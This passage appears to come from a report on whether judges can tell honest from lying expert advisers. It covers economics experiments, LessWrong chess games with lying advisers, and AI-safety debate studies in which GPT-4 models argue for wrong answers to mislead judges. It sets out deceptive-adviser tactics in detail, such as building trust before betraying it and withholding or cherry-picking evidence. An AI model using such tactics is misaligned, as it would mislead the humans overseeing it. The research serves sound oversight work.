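Opposing reasons helped judges where opposing letters had not, because a judge can sometimes check a reason without being able to find the answer. In an invented example, a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the judge must decide whether it is now (a) the same as before or (b) lower. The dishonest adviser says that the two changes cancel. The honest one says, "Try it with $100. It goes up to $120, and 20% of $120 is $24, so you end up at $96." A judge who had never thought of trying a number can confirm this in a few seconds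 without having to trust the adviser. Boudreau and McCubbins had expected reasons to help only if they were clear enough for judges to verify the answer themselves, and many evidently were.

The benefit of reasons looks smaller in earnings than in accuracy. Judges who read reasons earned 13 to 15 cents more per problem than the control group, about half the 29-cent gain with the $15 fine, whereas their gain in accuracy was more than three quarters of the fine's. Accuracy counts a blank the same as a wrong answer, so the difference suggests that the arguments also persuaded some judges to give wrong answers to problems they would otherwise have left blank. By one of the researchers' estimates, the gain in earnings over letters alone was not quite statistically significant.

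Charging the advisers $1 each time they gave a reason made no noticeable difference to the judges. But in related experiments by McCubbins and Rodriguez, participants who could exchange reasons with one another for free did better than people who could not communicate, while those who faced a small charge did worse.

Because the advisers used ready-made reasons, it is harder to say how the result would apply to real experts. A dishonest adviser did not have to invent a plausible mistake, and an honest one did not have to explain a solution well. A skilled liar who could choose errors to suit a particular judge might have been more misleading than one picking from a list.

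### Weaker judges and harder problems

Average improvements can be misleading if people need advice most when they can't solve a problem. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reanalyses the same experiments to see who benefited and on which problems. It divides judges at the median SAT maths score into a higher group, who scored 680 to 800, and a lower group, who scored 450 to 660. The lower group was not especially weak, since a score of 660 beat 87% of test takers nationwide. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The control group's success rates ranged from 6% to 46% on hard problems and from 54% to 90% on easy ones.

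The next table shows estimated earnings per problem, in cents, for the main arrangements. The maximum was 50 cents, but some of the statistical model's estimates exceed it.

| Arrangement | Lower SAT scores | Higher SAT scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Letters alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 fine | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
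| $1 fine | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Certain check | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Certain check and $2 fine | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 a time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Two unexplained letters did not help the lower-scoring judges, who earned 12 cents less per problem than the higher-scoring ones. Boudreau and McCubbins report that every fine, every check and both exchanges of reasons closed this gap, but they mean only that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The 12-cent gap with letters alone was significant but an 11-cent gap with paid reasons was not, and a 7-cent gap was significant among people working alone but not among those given free reasons.

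Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that weaker judges improved the most. The evidence for this is convincing with the $15 and $5 fines, where lower-scoring and higher-scoring judges earned practically the same, but not when the experts gave reasons. In that case, lower-scoring judges earned much more than they did alone, but so did higher-scoring judges, and the gap between them did not shrink.

Most arrangements left a significant gap between easy and hard problems. The gap disappeared with the $1 fine, with all three certain checks, and with a 50% check plus a $1 fine. It remained with the two larger fines, with the other 50% checks, and with reasons. Judges earned more with the $15 fine than with the $1 fine on both kinds of problem, but the gap remained with the $15 fine because they were almost perfect on the easy ones. On the hard ones they earned 40 cents, which is what a judge would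 earn by answering every problem and getting 90% right.

A more serious weakness of reasons is that they helped judges only on problems that most people could already solve. On these easy problems, judges who read an argument earned 41 to 45 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who saw only two letters. On hard problems, which most people could not solve, judges who read an argument earned 12 cents and those who saw only letters earned 13. A judge who answered every problem would need to be right only 62% of the time to earn 12 cents.

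Boudreau and McCubbins think that on hard problems, the advisers either gave reasons that were too difficult to follow or stopped giving reasons and accused each other of lying. The advisers were also fellow students who had seen the answer but may not have known why it was right, which may have contributed to the result. Mathematicians could have explained the right answer better, but they could also have argued better for a wrong one, so it is hard to guess which way a larger skill gap would have changed the result.

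This pattern agrees with what Milgrom and Roberts found about provable facts. On an easy problem, an adviser's working is close to a proof because the judge can check that it is right, so an honest adviser can defeat a liar even when the judge is fairly unsophisticated. On a hard problem, the judge can't tell a proof from something that looks like one, so the working is little better than cheap talk. A check that is certain to be right avoids this difficulty because the judge can rely on the letter without understanding the problem.

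### Would one adviser have done as well?

Boudreau and McCubbins compared two advisers with none, so we can't tell from their results what the second adviser contributed. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) compared two advisers with one in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento.

In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and the judge had to guess whether it was positive or negative. Whatever the number was, one adviser earned 800 points if the judge said "positive", and the other earned 800 if the judge said "negative". Unlike in the SAT trial, the judge knew which adviser wanted which answer. Both advisers saw the number and could report a different one, but they lost about 8 points for each unit of exaggeration. In half of the sessions, only one of the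 two advisers could report.

Judges could in theory have been right every time. The simplest method was to listen only to the adviser who wanted "positive" and to answer "positive" only if that adviser reported 96 or more. The adviser would have lost more than 800 points by reporting a number that high when the real one was negative. When the real number was positive, exaggerating up to 96 to be believed would have been worth the points lost.

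Judges fell far short of this. They were right 72.2% of the time with one adviser and 74.0% with two, and the second adviser did not significantly change their earnings. Two advisers together spent about twice as much on exaggeration as one adviser did. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for the economist Gordon Tullock's complaint that adversarial trials waste resources.

As in the SAT trial, the average combines very different results for agreement and disagreement. When both reports had the same sign, judges were right 95% of the time. When the signs differed, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Judges had good reason to trust matching reports here, because one of the two advisers had to be speaking against its own interest, and nobody would pay to do that falsely. But opposed advisers often disagree, and the judges had no good way to handle that.

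These judges also had no way to work on the question themselves. Judges in the SAT trial could, to an extent that varied from person to person and that the experimenters could not observe, a difference that Albertazzi and colleagues note. This may be why disagreement was harmless or even useful in the SAT trial but left judges guessing in this experiment. A student who half understands a maths problem can use an argument about it, whereas these judges had nothing to understand about a hidden number.

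Other experiments in which advisers gave no checkable reasons have had mixed results, according to a review by Albertazzi and colleagues. Battaglini and colleagues (2019) and Minozzi and Woon (2019) found that a second adviser did not improve decisions when the question was about a single quantity. Lai and colleagues (2015) found that a second adviser did help when the question had several parts. In that case, a judge can consult each adviser about the part on which the judge's and that adviser's interests agree. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested games of this kind in which judges could in theory learn everything. However, the judges usually learned only part of it, and advisers tended to exaggerate.

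Competition between experts can make judges worse off. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2023), sellers described the quality of their own products to a buyer. When sellers competed, they lied more often and buyers believed them more readily. Each seller knew only about their own product, so none could expose another's lie.

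## What happened when strong chess players lied to weaker ones?

In autumn 2023, a handful of volunteers tried something close to the chess oracles that Miller and colleagues had proposed, with people instead of programs as the advisers. A user named Zane organised the games on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. Zane credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI and who had suggested on Facebook that someone test whether people play better chess with advice from three experts when two of them are lying.

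Player A, the judge, is a weak player who makes all the moves against player B. B should normally beat A and lose to the three advisers, who share the role of C. One adviser, chosen at random, tries to help A win, while the other two try to make A lose, and A isn't told which is which. B's strength matters because A could beat a weak opponent without help, and even honest advice might not be enough against a very strong one. One reader objected that losing to a weaker opponent would be more revealing, because bad advice would be the obvious explanation.

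The organiser meant A to stand for people who ask AI systems how to make a more powerful AI safe. They can't solve the problem themselves, and some of the systems advising them may want them to fail. The analogy led to two rules. Advisers couldn't use chess engines, because they had to explain their own reasoning or lie about it. They also couldn't settle a disagreement by playing out the position against each other while A watched, because nobody can test a plan for AI in another galaxy before using it on Earth. The second rule is hard to enforce because, as another reader pointed out, an adviser who explains Black's next move and White's reply is already playing out part of the game in words.

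### The first game

Alex, the judge in the first game, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and his advisers at roughly 1500 to 1600. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) explain in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about five games in eight. The advantage grows quickly with the gap. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. The site rates it at 1600, but the organiser thought 1200 to 1300 was more realistic. If so, the standard rating formula implies that Alex alone would have scored between 5% and 15% against it, counting a draw as half a win.

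The organiser was also the honest adviser, and the liars were two other volunteers, Aphyer and Adam. The three advisers discussed the game with Alex in a group chat. The whole game was limited to three hours, and Alex could use nearly all of that time because the computer replied within seconds.

Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and number the rows 1 to 8 from White's side, so d6 is the square in the fourth column and sixth row. Alex played White. In the opening, the liars recommended sound moves to avoid being caught, and by move 17 Alex was a pawn ahead.

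White's first big mistake was to push a pawn to d6, two squares short of becoming a queen. Adam, a lying adviser, suggested the move, and hardly anyone objected. It got through because the organiser, who was the honest adviser, had checked two replies and found that White did well after both, but missed the one Black chose. Black moved a pawn to b6, attacking the bishop that guarded White's advanced pawn. According to an engine, White should then have retreated the bishop and given up the pawn. Alex instead followed the organiser's advice to push the pawn one square further, and Black captured it on move 23.

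On move 21, Alex could move his queen to d5, an active central square, or more cautiously to d3. The organiser favoured d5. Aphyer privately agreed that d5 was clearly best, so he argued against it, warning that Black might trap the queen there and that the organiser was probably planning this. Aphyer had made up the danger, but Alex believed him and chose d3. When the players checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that Black really could have trapped the queen on d5 and that d3 was the best move. Aphyer concluded that the largest effect of his advice had been to save Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

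By move 30, Alex was two pawns ahead and close to winning. The organiser recommended pushing a pawn to f7, next to Black's king. Black could capture it, but the exchanges that followed would remove the queens and rooks and leave White with what the organiser thought was a simple win. Everyone was suspicious, because a saboteur might well recommend giving away a pawn. Alex moved his queen instead. One move later he pushed the pawn, and this time it won Black's queen for a rook. The delay did no harm, but Alex had rejected the organiser's honest advice because it looked dishonest, which is the difficulty that Miller and colleagues had predicted for an honest oracle.

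Alex won the game. Adam had admitted during the last few moves that he was a liar, so the honest adviser was either Aphyer or the organiser. Alex put 70% on Aphyer, but it was the organiser. One wrong answer at 70% doesn't show that Alex was badly calibrated, but a better player could apparently tell more from the same conversation. Adam, who knew only his own role, was 90% sure by the end that the organiser was honest.

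Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves and did not try to test the advisers. He noticed who had recommended a move that turned out badly, avoided positions that looked risky, and took it as a strong signal when all three advisers agreed. This last rule makes sense when exactly one adviser is honest, because a unanimous recommendation must include the honest adviser's, whereas two advisers who agree may be the two liars. The rule does not help when the honest adviser makes a mistake, as on move 17.

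He also reported that the advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered on his own. He found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move improved his position than to find the best move. As far as he could remember, he played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended.

### The second game

Max, the judge in the second game, was new to chess. His advisers were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were the liars. Their opponent was Komodo 10, which the site rates at 1400, though that is again probably too high. The time limit was three hours, as before.

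Max was so unfamiliar with chess notation that he sometimes played a different move from the one under discussion. On move 15, for example, the advisers suggested moving a pawn to h6, but he moved one to g6. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max sided with Blake and Henri and kept his queen.

Despite this, he was doing well. According to the game record, he was three pawns ahead after 21 moves, with an equal number of pieces. His knight was attacking a white rook in the corner. But the two queens stood side by side, each able to capture the other, and his was unprotected. Blake suggested taking the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook at once, and White took his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later. If Max had captured White's queen first, he could have taken the rook a move later, because White would have had to spend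 a move recapturing.

The organiser blamed the loss mainly on time. Max was afraid of running out of time and seldom thought for long, and Blake took advantage of that. But the game took only a little over two of the three hours, so Max's fear hurt him more than the time limit did.

The organiser also worried that the larger skill gap had helped the liars. Max could not follow sequences longer than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. This may well explain the disagreement about exchanging queens, but it does not explain the decisive blunder, which White could refute with a single capture that even a beginner who knew the rules could have seen if he had stopped to look.

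After the game, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. When the organiser told him there were two, he correctly named Henri as the other, with 90% confidence. This may have affected how he weighed the advice during the game, because if only one of three advisers is lying, any two who agree must include an honest one. Blake and Henri's shared advice on move 17 would therefore have seemed safer than it was.

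### Choosing well and naming the liar

Alex made good decisions while trusting the wrong person, and Max named both liars but lost after following advice from one of them. Both results have other explanations, so they don't establish that spotting a liar is of little use.

Alex mistakenly trusted Aphyer, who planned to be almost entirely honest, win his confidence and betray him late in the game. But Aphyer overestimated Komodo, which gave away a pawn and a half in the opening and collapsed after move 25, so the game was over before he had done any real damage. Aphyer thought that with 15 more moves he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex.

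It is unclear when Max became sure that Blake was lying. He gave his opinion of Blake only after the game, and losing a queen on someone's advice is a good reason to suspect them. If he already suspected Blake on move 22, he was right but didn't act on it because he was hurrying. If he began to suspect Blake later, the game is no evidence of whether detecting a liar helps. The organiser could have distinguished the two possibilities by asking Max after every move how likely he thought it was that Blake was lying, much as Miller and colleagues had wanted to track the player's estimate of the chance of winning.

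### Two written debates

A dishonest adviser may lie on only two or three moves in a whole game. Richard Willis, a strong player who had volunteered for the games, thought it would be more efficient to argue about single difficult positions. In November 2023, he posted two in *AI debate* (Willis, 2023) and wrote the arguments for both sides himself, posing as AI systems. He asked readers not to use an engine and, if possible, not to move the pieces around.

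In the first position, the debate was already complete. Black could move the queen to c5 or exchange queens on b5. The honest side recommended c5, which was the stronger move, although the exchange also left Black better off than White. Three of the five readers who answered chose the exchange, including the two strongest, rated 2100 on the US scale and 1900 on Chess.com. Both were above the level Willis had intended the puzzle for. The 2100 player called the honest side's argument against the exchange total nonsense. Willis replied that the argument was what he really thought.

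The honest side's main argument was a sequence of nineteen moves, counting both players' moves, which readers could not picture without a board. One reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, spent more than twenty minutes on the position. He first leaned towards the honest side because his own analysis supported its move. But when he tried to follow the sequence, he could not see why White wouldn't take an undefended knight, and he began to suspect a trick. He had missed that taking the knight would have allowed checkmate in two moves. He also noticed that the honest side had left out a strong reply for Black that he had found himself. By then he was too tired to examine the liar's argument as closely, and he chose the liar's move with little confidence.

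The two readers who preferred the right move had unrelated reasons. One distrusted the dishonest side because it ignored some of the opponent's possible replies. The other thought the exchange looked more like a human move and guessed that Willis had found c5 with a computer. That reader was only about 60% confident in this theory, which relied on guessing how the puzzle was composed rather than judging the advice, and pointed out that it would partly invalidate the test if it was correct.

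In the second debate, readers could question both sides, but each side answered only its own questions and did not reply to the other. White had to choose between two pawn moves, h3 and h4. A chess engine rated the honest move, h3, at +2, meaning that White's advantage was worth about two extra pawns, and the dishonest move, h4, at −2. Bouacida and colleagues cite a statistic from about 405,000 past games in which an advantage of 2.4 pawns corresponds to a winning chance of about 80%. White could therefore expect to win roughly three games in four after h3 and lose roughly three in four after h4.

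One reader cross-examined both sides at length. He asked the honest side about alternative plans and a similar position, and asked the dishonest side how Black would respond to each pawn move. He then bluffed that he trusted neither side and would play one of two other moves, and asked each side which was better. He ended up 75% confident that the liar was honest, much more confident than he had been in the first debate, and chose h4. Either of the moves he had pretended to consider would have left the position even.

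The liar's case depended on the claim that Black could not safely answer h4 by capturing a pawn on g4. The liar gave a sequence in which White then won a rook for a less valuable piece, and the reader accepted that this ruled out the capture. The sequence was real, but it left Black with the better position. The reader's trick questions were all about a different reply, a knight move, so he never tested the claim about the capture.

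The honest side had even given him the answer when he asked about the two alternative moves. It said that after one of them, White would win material through the same sequence but Black would still be slightly better, because White's rooks would have little room to move. He did not apply this to the liar's recommendation, and the honest side could not point out the connection because the rules did not let it reply to the liar. Willis thought that asking the honest side directly about either of the liar's main claims would have exposed the disagreement, though he added that this would not settle which side the reader believed.

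The reader called himself "way overconfident" and thought he would have needed at least two more questions. He also said that he would never have found Black's advantage in a real game, and that even after looking six moves ahead with an engine, he could not see why Black was winning.

### Tactics on each side

Aphyer gave mostly good advice and earned trust that he never used. Adam took more risks, did more damage with the pawn push on move 17, and had lost nearly all of Alex's trust by the end. Adam thought one of his suggestions on move 7 may have made Alex suspicious, which would have been a bad reason for distrust, since the engine rated that suggestion about as good as the move Alex played.

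Aphyer's most successful tactic was to avoid arguing. On one move, the other two advisers recommended the same thing. Aphyer said it was fine, mentioned another move he might play instead, and left the choice to Alex. Alex played Aphyer's move without discussing it with anyone. Aphyer was more aggressive on move 21, when he accused the honest adviser of plotting and raised a danger that nobody could quickly rule out.

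Late in the game, Adam began recommending a pointless king move and stuck with it even though everyone else thought it was bad. He explained afterwards that he could not see a way to back down. The move had no immediate refutation, and an honest adviser would not change his mind just because two known liars and a weak player disagreed with him. Another reader thought Adam could have stood by the move but offered an acceptable alternative, as an honest adviser might.

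A titled player who volunteered for the games described a tactic that would be harder to catch. The volunteer wrote that weak players often miss the best move because they never notice it, and that when offered three moves, they will compare those carefully and overlook a fourth that gives checkmate. A liar could therefore recommend a poor move by truthfully comparing it with worse ones.

Honest advisers had fewer tactics available. After the pawn push on move 30 failed to convince anyone, the organiser wondered whether recommending less suspicious moves would have been better, but thought that being less than honest to help someone was risky and probably too hard to do well. One reader suggested doing it openly, with the adviser naming the best move, admitting that it looks suspicious, and recommending a safer one in case the judge doubts the adviser's honesty. This would help only if the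 safer move is nearly as good, and a liar could say the same thing.

Another reader, drawing on board games with secret traitors, argued that detail helps honest players, because invented details take effort and may contradict one another. In Willis's first debate, however, detail hurt the honest side. The readers could not check it, so one took its complexity as a sign of deceit. Willis found no good method. He concluded that arguing over long sequences of moves would never settle the matter, and that general principles would not either, since a liar can cite them just as easily.

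### Doubts about the design

These trials included only two games and a handful of readers. The readers were self-selected, and the two games differed in the judge, the advisers and the opponent, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Alex was unlikely to win based on his rating alone, but the rating estimates were rough and Komodo played badly. Neither judge played the same opponent without advice or with three honest advisers. A reader had suggested testing three honest advisers before the games began, because even honest experts can harm a player who takes one expert's opening move and another's follow-up.

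The organiser took the first game as a hopeful sign but listed several reasons for caution. The skill gap was smaller than planned, the time was short, and a real adversary would be less likely to correct someone else's mistake by accident. The liars had also been honest for half the game, whereas a more dangerous adviser might get many more chances to deceive and might need only one. Aphyer thought he had played his part too badly for anyone to learn much from the game about a superhuman liar.

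After the second game, readers disagreed about whether Max's confusion had spoiled the test. Some thought a beginner who misreads the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. One replied that people also get confused and make basic errors when they rely on experts in real life, and that a good adviser should anticipate this, for instance by explaining the notation. The organiser had not intended the confusion and thought it a poor match for the real problem. Conor and the organiser had both explained some notation during the game.

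The opponent also drew complaints, because computer players at this level seldom set traps, so a liar has to talk the judge into an active mistake and cannot just keep quiet about a danger. One reader suggested replacing each long game with several 20- or 30-minute games to get more data. The organiser answered that the advisers needed time to make their suggestions and the player needed time to weigh them.

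Willis also acknowledged flaws in his own debates. The two moves in the first position were too close in strength, and the board for the second initially lacked a white knight that the arguments relied on. Because he wrote both advisers' arguments, neither adviser could be fooled separately. When the reader bluffed, Willis saw through it, so both advisers did too.

In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, the organiser took up Willis's idea and planned a series of separate positions with anonymous advice, which would have stopped judges from relying on an adviser's record. Each position would have one move clearly better than the rest, preferably for reasons a judge could not confirm by calculating a few moves ahead. The advisers, who averaged about 2000 on the US rating scale, should almost always find the move, and the judges should have no chance of finding it alone. But in a later comment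 on the first game, the organiser wrote that the project never got beyond two games.

Nobody seems to have repeated the games on a larger scale. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 chess studies published from 2023 to 2026. Only seven examined how well people and AI perform together, and none of the studies of language models did. The ten kinds of evaluation in their classification do not include resistance to deliberately false advice.

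In the closest later study, the bad adviser was not trying to deceive anyone. Bouacida and colleagues gave 102 tournament players in Lebanon twenty positions and asked them to pick the correct engine evaluation from four options. The players then saw an adviser's answers, without reasons, and could revise their own. One adviser was an International Master who got 75% of the positions right, and the other was a casual player who got 15% right, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Half of the participants knew which adviser they were hearing from, and the rest knew only that either was equally likely.

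Players who did not know the source of their advice showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. When the adviser disagreed with them, the lower-rated half kept their first answer 64% of the time and the higher-rated half 80% of the time. Unidentified advisers were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the lower-rated players and 42% for the higher-rated ones working alone. The average player in either group would therefore have done better to copy the adviser every time.

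## When does a debate between an honest and a dishonest expert help the judge?

The readers of Willis's chess debates could not check most of what either side told them. Researchers studying debate for AI safety have mostly used stories instead, because an adviser can support a claim by quoting the text. Their questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, including science fiction stories like those described earlier. For each question, they keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and a different adviser argues for each.

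One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest adviser quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that anyone who wants live captives is probably a bounty hunter. The honest adviser quotes the same remark and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who has not read the story can see from the quotation that the ship talks about its masters, but can't confirm that bounty hunters never come up, because no quotation can show that something is missing from the story.

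The main experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024, and their advisers were either people or language models much weaker than today's. Later studies did not use a hidden story, and instead involved judges who already had an opinion or advisers who were usually right.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for the answers they were given. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

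The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look through the whole story. With only the story, they were right about 67% of the time. Adding the excerpts raised this to about 73%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to about 70%.

Judges who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds longer than those who saw just the excerpts. Most people need much longer than that to read two full-length arguments, so many judges must have skipped the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 judges said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, mostly out of mistrust. Their survey responses did not predict their accuracy. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments and answers with more excerpts, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong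 ones.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked separately, so nobody pointed out the liar's mistakes. They doubted that the time limit was the cause, because accuracy had hardly changed when they tried limits between 60 and 120 seconds.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the first explanation in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten new writers each attacked existing arguments and added excerpts of their own. The judges were the more accurate half of a group of 32, and they had five minutes for each judgement instead of 90 seconds. They could also abstain, which paid better on average unless they were at least 60% sure.

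Judges who saw only excerpts were right 75% of the time and wrong 17%. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time and wrong 20%. Adding rebuttals did not help, as judges were then right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. These differences could all be due to chance. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong on 13% or 14% of questions, whether or not they read arguments.

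Poorly written arguments do not explain the result. Two readers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals an average rating above 7 out of 10, and thought the ones for right answers were better. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension but might still help with highly technical questions.

### A hidden story and skilled debaters

In the experiment described earlier, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, let them question the advisers and set no time limit. Their advisers were also better at arguing. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The same people served as advisers and judges, though nobody judged a story they had read.

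The software marked genuine quotations, so a liar could not pass off an invented line of dialogue as real. A liar could still quote a misleading line. In a debate, the opponent could respond by quoting the sentences around it, but a consultant had no opponent to do this.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. They also needed less help in the debates, which averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. Debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues think consultants had to quote more because judges had little reason to believe anything else they said. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent has a chance to refute it and doesn't.

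Dishonest consultants persuaded judges of the wrong answer 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, so if honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. In just over half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could reply that the story had none. Participants discussed tactics in regular feedback sessions, and judges learned to ask for more of the text around a quotation, or for passages from the start and end of the story, where the consultant might not have chosen quotations in advance. Judges also described how the other answer might be true and asked the consultant to disprove it. A dishonest consultant then had to search for more evidence and might reveal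 something inconvenient.

Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% chance would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better in consultancies by not listening. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always claimed to be 74% sure would have averaged −0.83 before the time penalty, which averaged at most 0.2. The rest of the loss must have come from judges who were too sure of wrong answers. Judges were less overconfident in debates, but those who were at least 95% sure after a debate were still right only 88% of the time.

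In 46% of the roughly 25 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, which gave the other debater no chance to reply. Some honest debaters also said false things, usually because they had misread the story, but at least one lied deliberately, believing it would help. Judges' accuracy varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged.

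The comparison between the formats was not well controlled. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancies only in June, by which time some participants had changed. The judges also had much more practice with debates, which may account for part of the ten-point difference. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it remained so when the researchers adjusted for who was judging.

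### Language models as debaters

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as the adviser. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate gave no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human advisers did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that its clumsy lies gave judges a clear signal, whereas judges could still doubt an honest GPT-4 that made no obvious mistakes. Debate adds little if a single consultant's lies are already obvious.

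*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round, half the consultants' limit. The 21 human judges were paid annotators chosen from a group of 30, partly for how well they explained their decisions. The judges practised for five weeks before the main test, in which they made 953 judgements about 47 questions.

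Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a different, smaller set of questions.

In some debates, the judge could comment or ask a question after each round, and in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate either way, which surprised Khan and colleagues because a judge who asks questions can direct the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain. The mistakes were similar to those in the earlier experiment. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

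These judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. After debates they tended to be underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Judges of finished debates were at least 75% sure in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those judgements were right. Combining several judges' answers to the same question, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

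### Making the advisers more persuasive

If a liar gains more from persuasive skill than an honest adviser does, debate will become less reliable as models improve. To test this, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument. A second model, which had not seen the story and did not know the right answer, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. The procedure therefore favored persuasive arguments whether or not they were true.

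Machine judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because better arguments helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because better arguments helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models had learned to be honest during training, so they were poor at lying at first and had more room to improve at defending wrong answers than right ones.

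There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues showed them debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate in these debates than in GPT-4-Turbo's, and whether a consultant was honest affected their accuracy less when the consultant was a weaker model. That fits the results with machine judges. But the questions also differed, and a weaker model may understand the story less well or miss the best quotation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of persuasive skill.

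Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with skilled humans. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% vs. 78%), but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% vs. 80%). Both differences could be due to chance.

### Why did the results change after 2022?

The table compares how often human judges were right in the story experiments.

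| Advisers | What the judge could see of the story | No advisers | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | 67% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts | – | 70% |
| Freelance writers, with rebuttals | All of it, for five minutes | 75% with excerpts | – | 72% |
| Student debaters and researchers | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
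| GPT-4 | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues list three ways their experiment differed from that of Parrish and colleagues: their judges could not read the story, the judges could ask questions, and any debate could go on for another round, so a debater always had to expect a reply.

Questions are probably not the explanation, because judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did equally well without them. Those judges did well even though the debates had a fixed length, which let debaters lie in the last round without risking a reply. Studies with machine judges also give little reason to think that long exchanges are essential. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found no difference between one round and two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges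 Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on programming and logic puzzles, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Verified quotations alone can't explain the change either, because the excerpts in the 2022 experiments were also genuine. In the first of those experiments, judges could click on an excerpt to see it in context.

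That leaves access to the story as the most likely cause. A judge who can't see the story depends on the advisers for all information about it, while a judge who can search it needs them less and loses reading time to their arguments. Hiding the story also leaves more room for improvement, since people were right 60% of the time with only the question and about 75% of the time with the story and excerpts.

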